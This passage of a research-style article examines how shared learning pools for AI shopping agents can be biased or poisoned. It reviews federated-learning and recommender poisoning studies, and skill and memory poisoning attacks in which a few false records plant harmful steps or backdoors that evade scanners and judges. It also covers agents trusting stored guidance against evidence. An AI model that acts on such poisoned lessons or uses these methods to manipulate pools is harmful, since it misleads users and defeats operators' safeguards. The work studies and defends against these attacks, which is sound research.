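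| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

These three models are well behind those that run today's agents. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These newer agents did better on simple tasks with one clearly best product but still had strong position biases.

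All three models in the table respond to each change in the same direction, so agents that never communicate can still favour the same listing. Suppose a shop sells two equally good vacuum cleaners and labels one "Overall Pick". By the formula, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash would buy the labelled one 87% of the time. Two such agents would make the same purchase 77% of the time, compared with 50% without the label. These figures are rough because the estimates come from pages with more than two products.

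Ratings and review counts already pool human buyers' experience. Agents that read them share some information, even if they contribute nothing and never see one another's notes. A fair test of an agent pool has to show the same shop page to agents with and without access to the pool, so that it measures only what the pool adds.

Position bias pushes agents towards the same few products if a shop shows every visitor the same order, but scatters their purchases if the shop shuffles the page for each visitor. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving one product from the bottom right corner to the second or third place in the top row raised its selection rate about fivefold, from 4.5%. The bias persisted when the agents read a plain text list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce it.

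*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar set of shopping experiments with 17 agents. People seem far less sensitive than agents to order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges, according to the MIT Media Lab's summary of more than 80,000 experiments. A small advantage on the page could therefore produce a much larger majority among 100 agents than among 100 people.

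Sellers can exploit these shared tendencies without faking any contributions. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, to appeal to the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's market share by 23.6 percentage points.

### A market that responds to demand

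*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market that reacts to agents' choices, which the market in ACES does not. Each day for 30 days, agents for 50 companies each ranked their top three of 20 trucking firms. Each load went to the highest-ranked of the three with enough room. Each agent had one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability, and ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

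On the first day, the agents had no past transactions and could not see one another's choices. In the standard market, where all the agents used GPT, the most popular firm still received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on which firms were in the simulation. Together, the top three firms received 79% on average. When agents using each of the three models faced the same set of firms, they chose the same firm most often, which was the cheapest of the established firms with high reliability.

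That choice is sensible for one company but works poorly when 50 companies make it together. Most firms could carry between 27 and 70 tons a day, and the average load was 16 tons, so even a large firm had room for only about four loads. The remaining loads went to the agents' second or third choices, and firms that turned loads away raised their prices. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across the first five runs, the top three firms' share settled at 42%, more than twice the 18% that random choice would produce.

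Crowding also gave little-known firms a chance. One firm with a true reliability of 0.90 had a rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It went on to carry 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. Similar crowding would have helped Machine C, the better vacuum cleaner that no household would try. But crowding also almost doubled the average price and halved the companies' net benefit.

Slower price changes delayed the favourite's decline, but its share by day 30 was nearly the same. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that limited capacity caused demand to spread out and that prices determined how quickly this happened. Vacuum-cleaner purchases may not correct themselves in the same way, because a shop that can restock A will rarely turn a household away. An initial consensus on A could therefore last much longer.

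The experiment also provides a rare comparison of live pooled ratings with fixed ones. In one version, every completed delivery added a review to a firm's public rating, while in another the ratings stayed at their starting values. The top three firms ended with 46% of first choices when ratings were live and 43% when they were fixed, a difference well within chance. Displaying each firm's recent popularity had no clear effect either, but the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about ten percentage points. Because a firm's reliability had no bearing on whether a load arrived, agents also had less to gain from good ratings than a household choosing a vacuum cleaner would.

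Choices became much less alike when agents could see how much room each firm had left that day. The top three firms' share fell to 29%, and the companies' net benefit roughly doubled. Knowing what others had already taken gave agents a reason to choose something else. Mixing the three models had much less effect. The final share was 41%, compared with 46% for GPT alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

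Companies' real purchasing systems would probably agree with each other less than these agents did on the first day. All 50 agents had the same instructions apart from the stated priority, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the initial consensus as an upper bound.

### Whether users' preferences restore variety

The agents in the main ACES tests knew nothing about the people they were buying for. A personal agent would know its household's needs, which could make purchases more varied.

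Stated preferences strongly affect what agents choose. In ACES, agents told to prioritize price became much more sensitive to it and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, preferences such as a tight budget act almost like hard rules. In one of the freight markets, agents told to minimize cost paid an average of 0.50 per unit in the final week, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48 and hired firms that were about twice as reliable.

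A newer test suggests that mentioning a specific need can reverse the agents' consensus. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* describes the test, published in November 2026 by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and its partner The Prompting Company. When asked to choose between a Shark hair dryer and a more expensive Dyson, four shopping agents picked the Shark in 91% of runs. They picked the Dyson in 51% of runs when the request mentioned fine or colour-treated hair, and in 88% when it mentioned daily use.

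For graphic design software, the agents chose Canva in 78% of runs and never chose Adobe. When the request specified professional-level output, they chose Adobe every time. So stating a preference can make choices differ more between users with different needs, while making users with the same need choose more alike. In the vacuum-cleaner example, this would be ideal if each home got the machine that suits it. It would be less helpful if an agent treated "we'd prefer a quiet machine" as an absolute rule and rejected a much better machine for being slightly louder.

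These results call for caution because the firms have commercial interests, and EconoTimes reports how many prompts the firms used but not how they chose them. The study's measure of overlap between agents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap would occur by chance. If four agents each picked at random from the same three products, about 70% of their picks would match at least one other agent's.

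Unusual preferences may be harder to restore than common ones. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that language models do not consistently follow the profiles researchers assign them, especially profiles with uncommon preferences. An agent might therefore adapt well to pets, which many product reviews mention, but poorly to a resident who cannot bear a particular motor pitch. None of these experiments used an agent with months of a real user's history, which might represent such a preference better than a one-line profile.

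### Justified and unjustified agreement

Agreement is justified when, given accurate evidence, the shared choice is best for each user, as when a new brush made A suitable for homes with pets too. It isn't justified when agents choose a machine because of something that doesn't affect how well it serves the household, such as its place on the page or how often its name appeared in the model's training data.

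Purchase totals alone cannot show whether agents choose a product because it is better than the alternatives or because it appears more often in their training data. Amplifying, a company that studied which software tools Claude Code recommends, makes this point about its own results. If the agent picks a tool 90% of the time, the reason could be either one.

A controlled test could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. The researcher would first ask all 100 agents to choose without a pool, and then:

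1. Exchange the machines' names, labels and positions while leaving the specifications and test results attached to the original machines. Agents that choose on merit will continue to buy the same machine under its new name.
2. Exchange the machines' results for noise and pet hair while leaving everything else alone. Agents that choose on merit will switch.
3. Add a dog to some household profiles and remove it from others. Only the agents for those households should change their choice.
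4. Have households use both machines without seeing the brands, and record which one they prefer. This catches cases where all the agents reason well from a specification that is wrong.

Suppose 95 agents buy A at first, and 90 buy whatever carries A's name after the first swap. Most of the original agreement then came from the name or the listing. The test slightly undervalues brand names, because a name can carry real information about repairs or durability. The researcher could reduce this problem by adding each maker's repair record to the specifications.

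The same set-up can measure the effect of a pool. One random group of agents would use the pool and another would not, with both groups running the same model version at the same time. A before-and-after comparison would be unreliable because a model update could by itself change what the agents buy.

The researcher would also need to record how many households get the right machine, since similarity can stay the same while choices get much worse. Suppose the agents without a pool buy 95 As and five Bs, and the Bs go to homes with pets. Then 85 households have the right machine. If the agents with a pool buy 95 Bs and five As, and the As go to homes without pets, only 25 do. In both groups, the chance that two randomly chosen households own the same machine is about 90%.

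## Poisoning experiments on federated learning

A seller can also manipulate a pool into sending households to the wrong machine. Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation for years in federated learning, where a server averages model updates from many users' devices. Their experiments simulate phones and film viewers rather than personal agents, but they measure how many false contributors an attack needs.

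### Why a plain average is fragile

In an average of n equally weighted contributions, each one counts for 1/n, so a contributor must change its own contribution by n × d to move the average by d. In the earlier toy model, 80 agents sent −1 and 20 sent +1, so the average was −0.6 and every agent favoured A. Suppose the maker of B controls one of the 80. To raise the average by 1.2, that agent changes its update by 100 × 1.2 = 120 and sends +119 instead of −1. The average becomes +0.6, and every agent now favours B.

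The server can prevent this by capping the size of each update. A common version, called norm bounding, shrinks any update u whose length ‖u‖ is above a limit τ:

u → u · min(1, τ / ‖u‖)

With a limit of 1, the server cuts +119 to +1, and the average moves only from −0.6 to −0.58. Because the limit applies to each agent, the maker of B can no longer succeed by sending one extreme value and would have to control 31 of the 80 agents to make the average positive. If it adds fake accounts instead, 30 of them bring the average to −0.23, and it needs 61 to make the average positive.

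The cap has to cover everything that gives a contributor influence. Federated averaging gives more weight to agents with more data. If 99 honest agents report 100 training examples each and the false agent claims 9,900, its update gets half the total weight. The average then rises to +0.2 even though the update is within the cap.

### False data and false updates

Data poisoning means giving a device false training data and letting it compute an update as usual, while model poisoning means writing the update directly. Model poisoning is more powerful because normal training cannot produce arbitrary numbers. If training in the toy model always gives a value between −1 and +1, no invented purchase history will produce +119. Data poisoning is easier, since the attacker only has to use the app, whereas changing the update on someone else's phone requires breaking into its software.

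Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack makes the whole model less accurate, which a rival of the pool's operator might want. A targeted attack is meant to change a particular result, such as B's ranking, and leave everything else the same. A backdoor changes the output only when the input has a feature that the attacker chose. For example, the model might recommend B only to households that buy a certain brand of dog food. An operator that monitors overall accuracy has a reasonable chance of noticing an untargeted attack but could easily miss the other two.

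### Promoting one product

Federated recommenders are the closest tested equivalent of a pool that helps agents choose products. A federated recommender describes each user and each product with a list of numbers, and recommends products whose numbers match the user's. Each user's list stays on their device, but devices share the product lists and send the server proposed changes to them.

A device proposes changes only for products in its own training data, which contains the user's past choices and a random sample of other products for contrast. Rarely bought products therefore receive few honest updates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, calculate the expected share of updates for product j that come from malicious users:

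E = p / [(1 − p) · pⱼ + p]

Here p is the share of users who are malicious, and pⱼ is the chance that an honest user's training data includes the product. Suppose a pool has 10,000 honest agents, 100 of which have product B in their training data. The maker of B adds 100 fake agents that all send updates for B. These fakes are 1% of contributors but supply half of the updates for B. If all the honest agents had B in their data, the fakes would supply 1% of them.

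Researchers measure the success of such an attack with the exposure ratio, ER@K. It is the share of honest users who see the product in their top K recommendations, among those who have not already chosen it. If 90 households do not own B and 27 of them see it in their top ten, ER@10 is 30%. An agent that compares ten candidates may still reject B, so exposure does not always lead to a sale.

Two early attacks relied on information that an outsider might not have. *PipAttack* (2021) made the promoted product resemble popular ones, which required knowing which products were popular. According to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025), it also kept false updates close to genuine ones to avoid detection. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimated users' tastes from public activity such as likes and comments. It was highly effective when 3% of users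 were malicious and 1% of interactions were public. When Zhang and colleagues withheld this information in a test on film ratings, FedRecAttack had no effect, and PipAttack reached an exposure ratio of 26% in a simple recommender.

Zhang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can identify popular products from the shared model alone. The model represents each product as a list of numbers, and popular products' lists change more from round to round, so any participant that receives the model repeatedly can spot them. The attacker then either makes the promoted product resemble the popular ones or uses the popular ones as stand-ins for the users whose tastes it cannot see.

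Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Spattack* by promoting a product to one group of users while trying to hide it from everyone else. The attacker builds imitation profiles around products that the group tends to choose, such as walking sticks and medicines for older people. The attacker then sends false updates that move the promoted product towards these profiles and away from other users' profiles. On the vacuum-cleaner street, a seller could build the imitation profiles around dog food to reach homes with pets.

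The first three rows of the table show the stronger version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, and the last three show the attack by Yan and colleagues.

| Data | Malicious users | Measure | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 5% | Top ten | 93% in a simple recommender, 100% in a neural one |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 5% | Top ten | 98% simple, 100% neural |
| Amazon Digital Music | 5% | Top ten | 72% simple, 100% neural |
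| MovieLens-100K | 0.2% | Top five | 100% of the target group, 6% of others |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | Top five | 100% of the target group, 4% of others |
| Steam (video games) | 0.2% | Top five | 100% of the target group, 6% of others |

In MovieLens-1M, 0.1% is about six fake users among 6,040 real ones. The attack was less selective with longer lists, and the promoted product appeared in the top ten for between 12% and 58% of the users it was meant to avoid. Neither attack reduced the recommender's general accuracy much. On MovieLens-1M, for example, the stronger attack by Zhang and colleagues lowered the simple recommender's hit rate, a standard measure of accuracy, from 61.3% to 61.0%.

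False data can also promote a product in an ordinary recommender that collects everyone's records in one place. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that a promoted product gained exposure even when fake profiles made up only 0.05% of users. The profiles link the promoted product to a second product, which helps it reach the intended audience.

In the simple recommender on MovieLens-100K, the standard defences of capping updates or taking their median instead of their average almost eliminated exposure. In the neural recommender, exposure stayed at 100% under all six standard defences that Zhang and colleagues tried. Their own defence, which changes how honest devices train, reduced exposure to 1.25% or less in both recommenders.

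The formula for E helps explain why the median worked in the simple recommender. MovieLens-100K has only 1,682 films and its users have rated 106 on average, so random sampling alone puts an unwatched film in about 7% of users' training data. With 5% malicious users, roughly 44% of the updates for that film are false, which is just short of a majority. A shop with far more products and fewer purchases per customer would not have this protection. But the formula can't fully explain the result, because the median failed in the neural recommender on the same data. Yan and colleagues, who also used a neural recommender, found that the median weakened their attack when very few users were malicious but stopped working when about 1% were.

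### The case that real systems are safer

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that much of the research on poisoning assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Researchers studying the leading attacks had assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

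Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to feed false data to at most 0.1% of devices, or to control the updates of at most 0.01%, because these attacks are expensive and difficult. Each phone costs an attacker about $25, so even 0.01% of Gboard's devices, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to break into the phones' software, avoid security scans and keep the false code working whenever the app changes. A criminal who could do all this might prefer to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

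Large systems also use only a small sample of devices in each round. If a server picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, each round has about a 0.5% chance of including a malicious one. Over 500 rounds, malicious devices would take part in two or three on average.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks at these levels. With plain averaging, false data reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on an image task and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a task based on shopping records. False updates reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 82.9% and 76.4%. With simple defences such as a cap on update size, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of devices were malicious. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also effective against false data.

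The figures for plain averaging may be too favourable. Each run's score was the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so one very large false update could ruin the model late in training without lowering the score. The evidence for capped updates is stronger. In a separate test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending false updates, accuracy with a cap fell by less than five points.

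Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them good insight into production systems and an interest in showing that those systems were safe. The paper also assumes that the provider already keeps out fake accounts, and argues that a company facing millions of them should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

These findings don't contradict the results on recommenders, because an attack that promotes one product has a different aim and needs to dominate only that product's updates. But the 0.1% of users in the MovieLens-1M attack is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates. The public datasets are too small to test a share of 0.01%, which would be less than one of MovieLens-1M's 6,040 users.

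### Later tests

A cap limits how far an attacker can push the model in one round, but small pushes in the same direction can add up over many rounds. If a false agent moves the average by 0.02 per round and honest updates do not correct it, the average will have moved by 0.2 after ten rounds.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that earlier attacks often cancelled themselves out in this way. For most of the training, more than a third of a typical false update's components reversed direction from one round to the next. Their attack keeps pushing in one direction and eases off when the server seems to be filtering it out. It broke eight defences across five datasets, in many cases leaving the model no better than random guessing. But the test that motivated the design had one fake device for every five genuine ones,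 a share that Shejwalkar and colleagues would consider unrealistic. Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker does not need to buy or break into phones, because a laptop can imitate many of them with free software.

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the costs of fake and hijacked devices. It assumes that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1, but that only one in 100 has the target app and its user's real data. Getting 100 devices with real data therefore costs $10,000, compared with $100 for 100 fakes. The paper also tests a mixture in which the attacker takes data from a few real devices, uses an image generator to produce similar data, and gives that to the fakes. The table shows the results for an image task with 1,000 devices and a server that takes the median, when 20% of participants are malicious. Random guessing would be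 right 10% of the time.

| Malicious participants | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake devices | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 hijacked device and 249 fakes | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 hijacked devices and 244 fakes | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 hijacked devices | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Data from one real device made the fake devices almost as damaging as an attack that cost 80 times as much. The prices are assumptions, and Mozaffari and colleagues agree that well-protected services such as Gboard and Siri can keep out fake devices on this scale. They are more concerned about applications built on less secure third-party software.

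Random sampling protects a system only while attackers are rare. *XFED* (2026) tested false updates in a simulated system of 10,000 devices, 100 of which took part in each round. When 1% of the devices are malicious, a round has a 63% chance of including at least one, compared with 0.5% in the earlier calculation. The damage grew as the malicious share rose towards 30%, until the model was almost unusable.

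Other recent evidence partly supports the sceptics. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested backdoor attacks in a system where devices had different data, speeds and connections, and 1% to 10% of them were malicious. The server combined the devices' updates by plain averaging. Several attacks that had worked almost perfectly under ideal conditions became weak or unstable. One reached a high success rate on shopping data, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would probably notice. Other attacks still worked well on images and text, and one remained consistently effective on a set of hospital records.

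These conditions were realistic in some ways, but the simulation was unrealistically small. It had 100 devices and chose ten per round, so even a lone attacker would take part in about one round in ten. On the other hand, real systems may lack the simple defences that did well in 2021. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only three listed an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning.

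### When the contributors are software agents

Most of this dispute is about what share of contributors an attacker can control, and personal agents could make a large share much easier to control. An attacker can create a fake household agent with just an account and a running program, without having a phone or breaking into one. Because the attacker controls everything the program sends, submitting false updates is as easy as submitting false data, so there is no reason to expect the tenfold gap between the two limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for phones.

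A new pool will also be much smaller than Gboard. In a pool of 10,000 household agents, 0.1% is ten contributors, compared with a million in a pool of a billion devices.

Fake agents may also take part more often than honest ones. Suppose fake agents run on a reliable server and answer every request for an update, while honest agents are available only 20% of the time. If 1% of registered agents are fake, they will send nearly 5% of the updates. Sampling at random from the agents that are online would not correct this.

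In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a single malicious participant creates many fake (Sybil) identities to amplify its influence. An attacker could also use a language model to give each identity a plausible household history, much as Mozaffari and colleagues used an image generator to make fake devices more convincing.

The pool's operator can make fake agents more expensive, for example by accepting contributions only from paid accounts or from households that can prove they bought the product. Requiring proof of purchase would deter an outsider who wanted to damage the pool. It would deter the maker of B less, because the company could buy 100 of its own machines and get most of the money back as revenue.

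An attacker might be able to take over real agents instead of creating fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that someone could gain control of many phones at once by compromising a popular app. Compromising a widely shared skill could similarly give an attacker control of many personal agents, and the false contributions would then come from real households with genuine purchase histories.

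## Poisoning experiments on shared memories and skills

In an average, every false contribution has some effect, and a cap on its size keeps that effect small. In a pool of written lessons, a language model selects which lessons to keep. A false lesson has no effect if the model leaves it out, but if the model keeps it, the whole lesson goes into the shared skill. Every agent that loads the skill then reads the lesson as an instruction, with no sign that it came from a few strangers. The maker of B needed 61 fake accounts to outweigh 100 honest agents in the toy average with capped updates, but in a written pool it needs only enough false records to get one model to include its lesson.

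### Three false records among 30

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how many that takes in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. Most of their tests used SkillClaw, which turns many users' session records into shared skills. Their attack, PoisonedEvolution, assumes the attacker is a user who can read the current skill and contribute records, but can't see other people's records, edit the skill or change how the model updates it.

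The attack has to meet three conditions, which Chen and colleagues call inclusion, attribution and realization. The false records must get past any filter and reach the model. The model must then infer that the false step helped with the task and will help again. Finally, the step must still be in the finished skill after summarizing.

In each trial, the model received 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of them false, and updated the spreadsheet skill once. The false records promoted one of four kinds of harmful step, such as deleting source files or turning off safety checks. They used harmless placeholders instead of real targets. Across six language models, the harmful step entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, adding the step in 70 of 100 trials, while two other models added it every time.

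Smaller sets of trials varied the number of false records and the size of the batch:

| False records | Records in the batch | Trials in which the step entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

Three false records worked almost as well among 100 as among 30, so adding honest records barely helped. Effectiveness rose most between one false record and two, probably because two look like a pattern rather than an accident. An operator can't simply require more repetition, because genuine lessons from unusual households are also rare. If one household in 30 has a resident who can't bear a particular motor pitch, a batch of 30 records will mention the problem about once.

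The false records can arrive after honest ones, whereas the planted purchases that start a cascade have to come first. They also need to be common only among records about one skill, much as an attack on a federated recommender needs to dominate only one product's updates. If 27 of a pool's 10,000 honest agents shopped for a vacuum cleaner today, three fake agents could supply 10% of the vacuum-cleaner batch.

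The model rejected many clumsy attempts. The false step entered the skill in eight of 25 trials when it appeared as a stray remark, in 11 when it was scattered in fragments across records, and in all 25 when it seemed to explain why the task had gone well.

Chen and colleagues also tested a second system, Trace2Skill, where the step entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). In this test, Trace2Skill examined failed sessions to identify what had been missing. Turning off safety checks rarely seemed to be the missing step, and advice to do so entered the skill in only 28 of 150 trials, compared with 146 of 150 in SkillClaw. Advice to delete files entered in 124. If shopping pools behave similarly, one that learns from complaints might readily accept a false report about A's battery but ignore unexplained praise for B.

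Chen and colleagues ran the experiment with two optional SkillClaw checks switched off, one that judges the quality of each session and one that tests a new skill before release. The checks measure usefulness, not whether a source is trustworthy, so they might not have stopped the attack. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20%, compared with 18% for an agent with no skill. But SkillClaw's nightly test compares a new skill with the previous version, and Chen and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

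They also measured only what the skill file contained, not whether agents carried out the harmful step, and none of the tasks involved shopping. A false claim about battery life might be easier to insert unnoticed than an instruction to delete files, because it looks like ordinary product information. But a shopping agent could check the claim against published tests.

### A failed repeat and an attack with true records

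When Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedEvolution for their paper *SkillPoison*, the complete harmful behaviour never entered a skill in nine attempts on Trace2Skill and nine on another system, AutoSkill. But in the paper's main tests, which measured how often agents went on to make the intended mistake, PoisonedEvolution succeeded between 7% and 94% of the time, depending on the task and the system. Eighteen attempts is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival attack. Still, the spread suggests that 91% is the result for one set-up rather than a general success rate.

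In their own attack, which uses no false records, the attacker picks genuine, successful sessions in which some habit was appropriate and adds notes that credit the habit with the success. The model then writes the habit up as a general rule and leaves out the conditions under which it worked. For example, 15 genuine records from homes without pets could turn into a skill that recommends buying A to every household.

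With 15 such records, accuracy at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing fell from 79% to 4% on Trace2Skill. Accuracy on a programming task fell from 54% to 36%. The notes seem to have caused much of the drop. In a language task on AutoSkill, accuracy was 24% under the full attack and 96% without the notes. In pools such as FederatedSkill, each agent sends an explanation along with its proposed change, and that explanation is a natural place for a contributor to put such notes.

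The attacker in these tests could choose which records the system learned from, which one user of a large pool normally couldn't do. But a pool could end up with a similar selection by accident, for example if most of its early users had no pets.

### Poisoning through ordinary requests

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary user who only sends requests. The wording of the requests leads an honest agent to take an unwanted extra step, and the skill then learns to repeat that step from the genuine record of the session. This gives the skill a backdoor with a trigger that the attacker chooses. The attack could therefore work even if the provider recorded every session itself so that nobody could upload an invented one.

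When five of 40 records came from such requests, agents using the new skill took the unwanted step and still completed the task correctly in 39.4% of cases where the trigger was present. With 20 such records, the rate was 51.7%. More capable models were often more vulnerable, and GPT-5.5 reached about 70% on both systems in the study.

Luo and colleagues tested SkillOpt and Trace2Skill with prepared batches of records, not a live pool with many users. They argue that the threat also applies to SkillClaw and FederatedSkill but didn't test either one. The unwanted steps were harmless substitutes, such as adding a line to an answer.

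### Why agents believe a stored lesson

A false claim can be more persuasive when it comes from a shared memory than when another agent makes it directly. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) had teams of three agents discuss multiple-choice questions and vote on the answers. The teams kept records of discussions that had led to correct answers and looked up similar records before starting a new question. A malicious agent helped its team answer an earlier question correctly while adding a false claim about a later question to the record.

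The table shows how often the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's answer.

| Type of question | Malicious agent makes the claim in discussion | Claim comes only from memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Medical exams | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning problems | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |

Teams resisted planted claims best on reasoning problems, where agents could work out the answer themselves. In one medical case, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but followed the stored guidance. This suggests the agents trusted the record because it came from a past success, although the team's correct answer to the earlier question was not evidence that the planted claim was true.

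Trust may not explain the whole difference, because the memory could show the claim up to three times, and did so before the discussion began. The advantage also depended on the type of memory. With G-Memory, which organizes records and retrieves them more selectively, a claim from memory alone changed 13.9% of the answers about misconceptions, compared with 25.3% for a claim made in discussion. Claims from memory still changed more answers for the other two types of question, but by a smaller margin.

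The attacker also had large advantages, since it made up a third of the team and knew the later question in advance. The maker of B would have an advantage similar to the second, because it can safely assume that some agents will soon compare A with B.

### Brand recommendations

The experiment closest to an ordinary shopping choice is in a forthcoming paper, *MEMORY Wins All*, by Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027). They ran a personal agent on OpenClaw and gave it 50 brand comparisons in categories including technology, food, cars and cryptocurrency. Before the attack, between 11% and 47% of answers favoured the brand the attacker wanted to promote, depending on which of seven models the agent used. After biased social media comments entered the agent's memory, that share rose to between 97% and 100%.

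The attack required the user to first install a skill for summarizing social media that the attacker had published. This skill selected the attacker's comments for storage. In a test with one of the models, 22% of answers favoured the attacker's brand without that selection, compared with 27% without any attack. So the experiment gives little reason to think that a few biased comments would sway an agent by themselves. The larger danger was the skill, which passed eight security scanners and the checks at OpenClaw's official skill marketplace.

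Each agent kept a private memory, so the experiment did not test pooled learning. But if all 100 households installed the same skill, it could give their agents the same bias even if no agent contributed to a pool. The researchers measured recommendations rather than purchases.

A model's existing knowledge offered some protection. In a separate test on conspiracy claims about historical events, the model gave the attacker's answer 28% of the time when stored comments contradicted that knowledge. The figure rose to 63% when Seo and colleagues replaced the familiar names with invented ones. A seller might therefore find it easier to mislead agents about a new vacuum cleaner than about a well-known one.

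### Cleaning up a poisoned skill

An operator that finds a false star rating can delete it and recalculate the average. But deleting the false records a skill was learned from does not change the skill, which the operator also has to rebuild or remove.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *SkillJack* that poisoned skills can keep causing violations after the original records are deleted. In a system called SkillX, the skills produced a violation in ten of 25 tasks before the deletion and in eight afterwards. The paper reports this as 80% persistence, though the drop from ten to eight could easily be chance. The researchers used one language model and counted a violation when an automated check flagged the skill selected for the task, so they did not observe real harm.

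The operator may also have trouble recognizing the poisoned skill. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the 65 poisoned records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. Each record produced about four skills, some of which may have been harmless, so the 11.4% figure probably exaggerates how well the poison was hidden. But the skills' reassuring names and descriptions did make the judge less likely to flag them. In a sample, it flagged 36.7% when shown only their content and 10% when also shown their names and descriptions.

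Screening records before a model rewrites them therefore looks more promising than screening the finished skills. It would be less effective against SkillPoison, whose records describe real successes.

New clean records may not repair the damage either. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the backdoor still worked in 42% to 47% of cases after up to five more updates from clean sessions. This is probably because the clean sessions never contained the trigger, so they gave the model no evidence against the hidden rule.

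### The self-confirming loop

The experiments with PoisonedEvolution stopped after one update, but a real pool would keep updating. Chen and colleagues warn, though they did not test it, that agents following a poisoned skill will produce records that repeat the false step, which could make it look as though many users had independently confirmed it.

Suppose three fake agents add a line to the vacuum-cleaner skill saying that A's battery dies after ten minutes. The next day, 30 real households shop for a vacuum cleaner, and 27 of their agents follow the skill, reject A and buy B. The pool now has 27 records from real households that repeat the claim. A check that requires support from several independent users would accept the claim, even though none of those households had tested A's battery. The same double counting occurs when several agents paraphrase one household's trial.

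Bad results could break the loop, but a shopping agent's session usually ends when the order goes through. If the pool counts a completed order as a success, all 27 records will count as successes, whether or not the households later like their machines. Even a satisfied owner of B provides no evidence about A's battery. As with machine C, the pool can't correct a low rating for a product that nobody buys.

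Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that an agent refining its own skills may treat every step that ran without an error as validated and build later versions around those steps. Their analysis excludes memories shared by several users.

*MemoryDojo*, by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), provides evidence that poison can copy itself within one user's memory. The researchers inserted one malicious instruction into something an agent read, then tracked it through later sessions in five memory systems. When they refined the instructions for each system, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one later copy, sometimes along with the original.

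Other results suggest the loop could be weak or slow. When the agents in *MemoryDojo* started with about 50 sessions of clean history, the poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), which studied repeated updates without an attacker, found that skills changed only occasionally because new versions had to pass validation. Such validation could keep a false step from spreading, but it could also prevent the correction of one already in a skill.

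To measure the feedback loop, Chen and colleagues suggest tracking which version of a skill influenced each record and testing what happens without the suspect skill. In the vacuum-cleaner example, the operator could withhold the new skill from ten randomly chosen households. If their agents kept buying vacuum A and its battery lasted 40 minutes, the pool would have records that contradicted the claim and that the skill had not influenced.

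## Manipulation and safeguards in deployed systems

Companies have started planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried this with about 50 different prompts. Its security researchers found the prompts by examining links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic.

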